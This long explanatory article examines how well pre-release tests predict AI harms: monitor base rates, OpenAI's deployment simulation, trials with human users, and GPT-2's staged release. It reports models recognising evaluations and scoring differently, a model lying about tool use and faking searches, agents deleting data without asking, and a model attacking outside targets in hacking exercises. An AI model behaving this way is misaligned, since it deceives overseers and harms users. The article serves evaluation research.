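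Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute, rather than the probability of any useful instructions. In a smaller experiment with full replies, the team correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas large systems answer billions. They also assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of question after release, so the method accounts for the size of a test but not for a change of context.

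A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), shows how to estimate the probabilities themselves from fewer replies. The method alters a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collects its replies, and weights each one by how likely the original model was to give it. It can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, but it requires access to the model's weights. The paper also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. For one question about making someone feel inferior, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised a model's risk from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700.

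Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, can estimate the probability of rare behaviour with as few as 200 trials and no access to the weights. However, they use artificially generated prompts, and warn that their estimates do not predict how often users will see the behaviour. Deployment simulation uses real conversations, but Williams and colleagues note that a million of them would probably not reveal a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

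### False alarms

After release, the logs almost certainly contain the harmful conversations, along with millions of harmless ones. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector has 90 per cent sensitivity (it flags 90 per cent of harmful conversations) and 99.9 per cent specificity (it does not flag 99.9 per cent of harmless ones). In 10 million conversations, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, which makes about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 8 per cent of its alerts are correct.

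The share depends heavily on the base rate, even though the detector stays the same:

| Base rate | Harmful conversations in 10 million | Found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

A published accuracy figure can therefore mislead readers who ignore the base rate behind it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, assumes that 8 per cent of cases are harmful. At that rate, 99 per cent of this detector's alerts would be correct.

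A specificity of 99.9 per cent is also optimistic. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares detectors at settings that flag up to 5 per cent of safe items, and the best catches 93.2 per cent of harmful replies. If that detector flagged 5 per cent of the harmless conversations in the example, it would raise about 500,000 false alarms, and one alert in 540 would be real. Specificity also changes with the traffic, so context dependence is a problem for monitors as well as for tests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), settings that flagged 1 per cent of one collection of ordinary prompts flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 per cent of another.

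By the rule of three, confirming that a detector has a specificity of 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study of a commercial detector, found no false alarms in three categories of harm, but it tested only about 115 harmless English messages in each. The true false-alarm rate could still have been 3.2 per cent. At that rate, if 1 message in 100 were harmful, perhaps only one alert in five would be correct.

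Newborn screening has the same problem. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a test for a disorder that affects perhaps 1 baby in 250,000. The test had given no positive results in 13,000 babies before it flagged Casey, the child of one of the three. Casey turned out to be healthy. Before that was known, the chance that Casey had the disorder was 100 per cent if the test never gave false alarms and 1.7 per cent if its false-alarm rate was at the upper bound of 3 in 13,000.

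### What reviewers can learn from the alerts

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would read about 12 alerts for every real case. If the company employs enough reviewers, this is much more practical than reading 10,000 random conversations to find one, but acting on alerts automatically would be risky. If the health chatbot sent every flagged user to hospital, about 11 of every 12 would go needlessly.

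Reviewers can discover that a fault exists without reading every alert. When 8 per cent of alerts are real, reading 35 random alerts gives them a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one real case. They would have to read about 30,000 random conversations for the same chance. Even a monitor with many false alarms can therefore lead quickly to a repair, if someone thought to build a detector for that fault. Finding every person who received a dangerous reply takes far more reading.

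A company could also run a second detector on the alerts. If it was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 810 of the 900 real cases and only about 10 of the false alarms. Two detectors trained on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

The 100 cases that the first detector missed are harder to study. They are spread among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, and a doctor would have to read about 300,000 of those for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, so checking the detector's sensitivity by random reading would take a great deal of work. Zhao describes a method from software testing that samples suspicious cases more heavily and then corrects for the oversampling. Doctors could mostly read conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold, along with a smaller random sample of the rest.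 They would still almost never see a dangerous reply that the detector had scored as completely harmless.

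## Release forecasts checked against real use

Checking a test's predictive validity requires writing down a forecast, counting what happens after release and comparing the two. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for successive versions of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, using deployment simulation.

The argument for deployment simulation is based on three criticisms of ordinary safety tests: they cover too few of the ways people use a model, their writers choose prompts likely to cause trouble, and models often recognise them as tests. Deployment simulation uses real conversations, which should avoid most of these problems.

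### How the simulation works

First, the team takes a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model and cuts off each conversation just after the sampled message. If the maker of the health chatbot did this, one conversation might end with a man who has been describing indigestion saying that his left arm aches.

Second, the unreleased model writes the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product. It writes only one reply because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

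Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking. Fourth, the team adds any important ones to its list, finalises the instructions an AI grader will follow for each kind, and counts how often each occurs. These counts are the forecast, which managers can use to decide whether to release the model.

Fifth, after release, the same graders count the same behaviours in real conversations. The team then checks whether its list missed anything important, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close each forecast was to the observed rate.

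The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The graders tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of unwanted content, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

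Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing hard-prompt tests, which cover nine of the 20 behaviours and reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each behaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Some rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. For the behaviours that both methods covered, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 92 per cent of these changes, compared with 54 per cent for the hard-prompt tests. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of them.

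The first two percentages come from only 13 cases. The simulation got 12 right and the hard-prompt tests got seven. Three of the hard-prompt tests' six failures concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the tests could not show any change. Without those three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the hard-prompt tests got seven out of ten.

The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was calculated on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 2 like a rise from 100 to 200. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because some behaviours are common in every model and others are rare in every model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, and using the previous model's rates as the forecast gave about 0.87.

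The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or about 7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some much worse. The rates here are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
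|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that the new model would lie about its tools three times as often as the old one. For the last three behaviours, however, it forecast a fall from the old model's rate, and the real rate rose. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. This behaviour is probably a minor nuisance, but underestimating dangerous medical advice by the same factor could be very serious.

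On average, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming no change, although they were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it had made the observed counts. The simulation did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rates had changed less. Assuming no change naturally works well when little changes, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The average score also depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation slightly ahead.

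The timing of the forecasts weakens the result further. The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. All the GPT-5.4 results above use the new forecasts, which came too late to affect the release decision. The original forecasts did not beat either of the simpler methods by a statistically significant margin.

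After seeing the outcomes, the team also found two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. With the errors fixed, the simulation still beat the hard-prompt tests for six of nine behaviours, but the team does not treat this as a confirmed prediction. The team's openness about these problems makes the study more credible, but the 92 per cent figure overstates the case for the method.

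The automated audit did better than the forecasts at the important task of finding new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later simulated that release. This partly answers the objection that evaluators can only test for harms they have already imagined. It is only one example, though, and GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator fairly often, which probably made the behavior easier to find.

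### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because users' messages change, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages a second time. Since the messages were the same, any systematic gap between the simulated and real rates came from the simulation. They then compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to messages from GPT-5.2's users to isolate the effect of the change in messages.

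Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. The team suspects the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the test replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and has since fixed the mismatch.

This is some evidence against the view that context makes misbehaviour too hard to predict, because the change of context between the two models harmed the forecasts less than an engineering fault did. However, the study only compared a general chatbot with its replacement a few months later, and most people were presumably using both for much the same things. Even then, rates changed a good deal while a single model was in use. For the median behaviour, they changed more during that use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also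 updating the models' instructions during that time. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

Simulation is harder for agents, models that take actions such as editing files or sending requests over a network. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate the responses from files and services, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge model compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing, once the second model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some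 services.

### Forecasts from public conversations

OpenAI notes in a companion post that outside evaluators generally cannot see the private conversations these forecasts rely on. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations anonymised and released.

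The team ran 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time; guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either, and the graders relied on it to detect dishonesty. Without the reasoning, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

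An auditor with public data could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common in a chatbot, but would often be wrong about which of two models was safer. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', since its conversations came from ChatGPT. An auditor of the health chatbot would probably need a public collection of conversations with patients.

### Models that recognise tests

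Realistic questions are not enough if a model behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test. To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the kind of traditional test, it classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as a prompt that read like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

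A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of being tested. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model wrote that someone was testing it in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. These figures leave out any suspicion that the model did not write down.

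A model can behave worse when it knows that it is being tested. According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a company article about OpenAI's research, all six models in a November 2026 study looked less safe in tests than in real work. In one experiment, researchers told GPT-6.1 Sol that a test measured whether it respected warnings, and it passed 92 per cent of the time. When they told it that the same test measured whether it resisted prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads), it passed 18 per cent of the time. The effect of evaluation awareness therefore depends on what the model thinks the test is for, so a developer can't correct for it by lowering every score a little.

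Newer models may recognise even simulations based on real work. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model, reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the tasks. The figure was 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, though those came from several different models.

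In this simulation a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by its predecessor 73 times. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags. Its better record is therefore probably not just due to recognising the test, unless it often recognised the test without writing that down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was more cautious about its own tests, where Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

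### How the format of a test changes the score

Safety scores also depend on how the questions are asked. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored replies. Each model answered the same questions directly and inside three scaffolds. A scaffold is software that a product wraps around a model to plan, check or divide up its work.

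In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options, which changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The gap was largest for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, on which models scored 19.6 points higher without the options. The model with the best sycophancy score also changed, from GPT-5.2 with the options to Claude Opus 4.6 without them. Simple software marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the rest, so some of the difference may come from the marking.

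Two of the three scaffolds hardly changed the average score. The third splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, which Gringras again links to the format, because the splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options. The effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

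A clinic that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model therefore can't subtract a standard amount from the published safety score to account for its own software. It has to test the product it will use. Gringras did not compare any of the scores with real use, so the study shows that the scores differ but not which one best predicts harm.

The rules of a task can matter even more than its format. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it could apparently reach the internet. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the rules more clearly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Both figures are useful, but turning them into a forecast requires knowing how clearly real users would word their rules.

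### Forecasts for later releases

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation for real releases. In July 2026 it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, and about 40 per cent fewer disallowed replies about mental health. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company decided that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk, because the rate would rise only from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent.

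OpenAI also simulated its own staff using the model as a coding agent. It forecast an increase in actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. When it monitored the staff's real use, it found increases of a similar size. This is useful confirmation, though the system card gives few details.

The public forecasts have been checked less. OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. Two months later, the safety and alignment sections of the system card for GPT-6 Astra contained no check of the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6. A developer could keep improving its simulation and still check earlier forecasts fairly by saving the old version and running it again after release.

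No other developer or outside auditor seems to have published a replication, so the evidence comes from one company studying its own products, with data that nobody else can inspect.

### What the forecasts leave out

Deployment simulation estimates only part of the expected harm. Williams and colleagues counted bad replies but did not find out whether anyone was hurt. If GPT-5.4 falsely told a thousand people that it had checked a fact, they would count a thousand failures, whether the fact was a film's release date or the safe dose of a drug.

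The same graders scored both the forecasts and the outcomes. If they missed half the dangerous replies both before and after release, the forecast could look accurate even though both figures were half the true rate. Rerunning the graders would not reveal this error, but doctors could catch it by reading a sample of the health chatbot's replies.

The data exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Another company's health chatbot would therefore be missing, as would a conversation in which a patient attached a photograph of a rash. The method also can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000 or predict new kinds of use. If a new model could read X-rays well, people would start sending it X-rays, but conversations with the old model would contain few such requests.

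This kind of prediction depends on earlier monitoring. Forecasters take the questions from the old model's logs and much of the list of behaviours to count from past failures, then check the forecast against the new model's logs. A company with good logs can forecast its next model much better than one without, so at least for an established product, spending on monitoring also improves prediction. A company launching its first health chatbot has no logs and would have to begin with public conversations or a small trial. It could then use the trial conversations to test each new version before offering it to more patients.

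## Experiments with human users

Deployment simulation can forecast how often a model will give a bad reply, but not what people will do after reading one. To find out, researchers recruit people, let some use the model and compare them with others who don't. A trial like this, run before release, is another form of predictive evaluation.

### Chatbots as medical advisers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested something very close to the hypothetical health chatbot on 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

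The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups discussed a scenario with a chatbot, each with a different one (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

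| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | no significant difference from people using the models |

People who used a chatbot were therefore worse at naming a relevant condition than people who did not. (The control group's 47 per cent comes from a news report, heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.)

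The trial by Bean and colleagues is better evidence that these chatbots did not help than that they did harm. They write in a summary for the public that "people are better off not using chatbots", and people without chatbots were better at naming conditions, including the most serious ones. But the chatbots made no detectable difference to where people chose to seek help, which matters more to a patient's health. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

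### Where the information was lost

Performance first dropped in the conversations with real users, where the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

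More information was lost later, when participants left out conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 per cent were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

On average across the three models, a model working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases. With a real user, the model mentioned one in about 69 of 100 cases and the user reported one in fewer than 35, so the larger drop was between what the model mentioned and what the user reported.

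A developer with only the logs would see the first loss but not the second. If the chatbot mentioned meningitis and the user forgot about it, an automated detector would probably count the conversation as a success. A trial before release could reveal this failure, which ordinary monitoring would miss.

### Whether tests without people predicted the result

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the same problem. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the pass mark of about 60 per cent, but their scores on the questions for a scenario were largely uncorrelated with how well people handled that scenario. In several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right.

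The team then replaced the participants with simulated patients, each played by a second language model, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, about halfway between the real users' score and the models' own. They chose the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time, which was no lower than the models' own score.

The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. When simulated patients chose correctly 10 percentage points more often in a scenario, real people did so only about 2 to 3 points more often. The simulated patients' performance at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's.

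These comparisons are less precise than the main result because each rests on ten scenarios per model. The team also added them after registering its plan. They concern which scenarios go wrong, and three models are too few to show much about whether simulated patients would correctly rank one chatbot above another.

Later work on simulated people is not much more encouraging. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used language models to simulate the participants in a real vaccination trial. Models that had not seen the trial's data produced vaccination rates far from the real ones. Further training on related studies and a pilot made the simulated participants more like the real ones, but the forecasts of the trial's results were still no more accurate than forecasts made without a model. The trial did not involve chatbots, so it is relevant only to the general idea of using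 models in place of people.

### Newer models and better-trained users

The medical trial ran from August to October 2024, and the models it tested are now very old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on benchmarks but did not know whether people using them would do better too.

One of the researchers, a GP, wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer chatbots suggest the same problems remain, but did not name the studies. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with models from 2026. A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare DeepSeek with a search engine. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public.

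OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* analyses 960 of its replies to variations on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. The chatbot recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies. For example, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours for a life-threatening complication of diabetes. No human users took part, so the test does not show whether people now communicate better with chatbots, but such tests can find serious faults in a model's own advice.

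Users' knowledge probably also matters. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students in which those with a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a plausible answer. But training is not enough by itself. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. A clinic that tested the health chatbot on its own staff would learn little about how it would work for patients.

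### Three kinds of test on the same application

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares testing methods as part of a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss a television series without giving away the plot.

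NIST used red teaming, field tests and what it calls model testing, in which it gave an application a fixed script of prompts. Annotators assessed 508 of the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk:

| | Route finder | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
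| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns that comparisons across columns are meaningless because each column covers a different application and task. The table does not show, for example, that the route finder is safer than the meal planner. Within a column, the methods gave quite different results. The script made the route finder look safer than the tests with people did, and made the meal planner look riskier.

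The scripts were very short, which may explain much of this. All eight prompts for the meal planner were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone who wanted the food as raw as possible. Field testers instead planned meals that suited their own diets. The route finder's script had five questions, all about a trip to Baltimore.

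Some of the disagreement also comes from the scoring, because the red-team and field scores include the testers' own opinions and the script's score does not. When only the annotators' ratings are counted, the meal planner scored 6.30 on the script, 3.74 in red teaming and 3.56 in the field test. The route finder scored 0.72, 3.52 and 3.06. Red teaming and the field test then nearly agree, including for the television guide, while the script differs from both. The similar scores for deliberate attacks and ordinary use are slightly surprising, and the scale may not be sensitive enough to separate them.

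In these examples, each application's overall score is the highest of its three scores, so the meal planner's overall risk of 6.30 depends entirely on eight prompts about a barbecue. Annotators saw the whole conversation but still answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 initial judgements of whether an application had broken a rule.

The pilot was small, and NIST did not compare the scores with what happened in real use, so the results cannot show which method predicts harm best. NIST's plans for ARIA allow for field tests with several thousand people, which would help answer that question if someone also followed the same applications after release. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

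### Novices in biology

Many governments and AI companies worry that a language model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and benchmarks give them some reason to. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on one test of practical laboratory problems.

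Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use language models and others only the internet. The models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four, which would raise a novice's score from 20 per cent to about 51. Expert scores were available for four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat experts without them on three. Models working alone often did better still. The trial was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions.

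Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet and leading models with the safety filters switched off, and the other half to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without.

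People with access to models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis designed after the trial, the team estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial on a computer confirmed what the benchmarks had suggested, though people using the models did worse than the models alone. The laboratory trial mostly did not confirm it. Expert forecasters had also overestimated the effect, predicting that 27 per cent of people with models and 12 per cent of people without would complete the core tasks. The laboratory result does not show that the models of late 2026 are harmless. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a one-in-three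 chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because the models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

In both medicine and laboratory biology, tests on models alone overstated what people could achieve with the models' help. This error makes a health chatbot look safer than it is, but it makes a model that might help with weapons look more dangerous than it is. A developer therefore cannot assume that a test without human users errs on the side of caution.

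Experiments with human users vary widely in how much money and time they take. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, plus the cost of staff and software. The laboratory trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. Large trials are still possible before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that recruited 527 teams of non-experts to compare access to an unreleased model with access to the internet, on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

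### Emotional reliance

Some harms develop over many conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

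People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The voice versions at first appeared better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The link with heavy use is weaker evidence than it looks because the team randomly assigned the type of chatbot but let people decide how much to use it. Those who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more often. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial also could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

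The experiment neither confirmed nor contradicted the tests run without human users, because those tests measure something different. OpenAI's simulation, for example, counts replies that encourage emotional reliance, and a developer could halve that count without knowing whether users would feel less lonely.

### Long-term effects, unusual users and other people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. It lists common weaknesses, including short, artificial tasks, narrow groups of participants and models that change quickly. The models in the laboratory trial changed partway through, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and the researchers made it available.

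The longest of these trials lasted eight weeks. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* uses the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking short-term performance for a lasting effect, and notes that educational systems that help students finish a task often don't improve what they remember later. A trial with two imaginary illnesses likewise cannot show whether people who rely on the health chatbot for years gradually stop calling their doctor. A trial lasting several years could show this, but the developer would have replaced the model long before the trial ended.

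Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If one user in 1,000 is having delusions that a chatbot might reinforce, a trial with 1,298 participants would include only one or two such people. Researchers could recruit more of them, but an ethics committee might well refuse to let them test a possibly harmful chatbot on people in crisis. Bean and colleagues used imaginary symptoms partly to protect their participants, so none of them had to make decisions while frightened or in pain. Rare outcomes are just as hard to study. By the rule of three, a disaster that never occurred in a group's 600 responses could still occur as often as once in 200.

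None of these trials measured harm to anyone except the participants. If the health chatbot sent thousands of healthy people to hospital, for example, other patients would wait longer. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbots made people seek more urgent care, but they recommend monitoring for this as use grows. A trial that randomises individuals would largely fail to detect the longer waits, because people in both groups would queue at the same hospitals. Researchers could randomise whole towns, but each town would then count as roughly one observation, as *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* explains for trials that randomise villages. A precise estimate would take dozens of towns, and giving the chatbot to that many people would in effect be releasing it.

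## Predictions of social harm and how they turned out

Researchers can rarely experiment on a whole society, so they mostly have to check forecasts of social harm against what happened afterwards. Two forecasts about generative AI are old enough to check: OpenAI's 2019 warning about its text generator GPT-2, and the widespread warning that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections.

### GPT-2 and machine-written propaganda

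In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 per cent of the full size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four things that malicious people might do with such a model: generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing.

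In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, leaving time between them to look for misuse. Meanwhile, selected partners would study the versions it was still holding back. In August it released a version about half the full size. It planned to release the full model a few months later, unless its partners' findings or malicious use of the August version persuaded it not to.

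OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, reporting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One of its partners, a centre that studies extremism, had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to go ahead with the release.

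The lack of reported misuse is limited evidence, because at the time of OpenAI's report the public had had the August version for only about three months and had no access to the full model. Spammers also have no reason to announce which software they use, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

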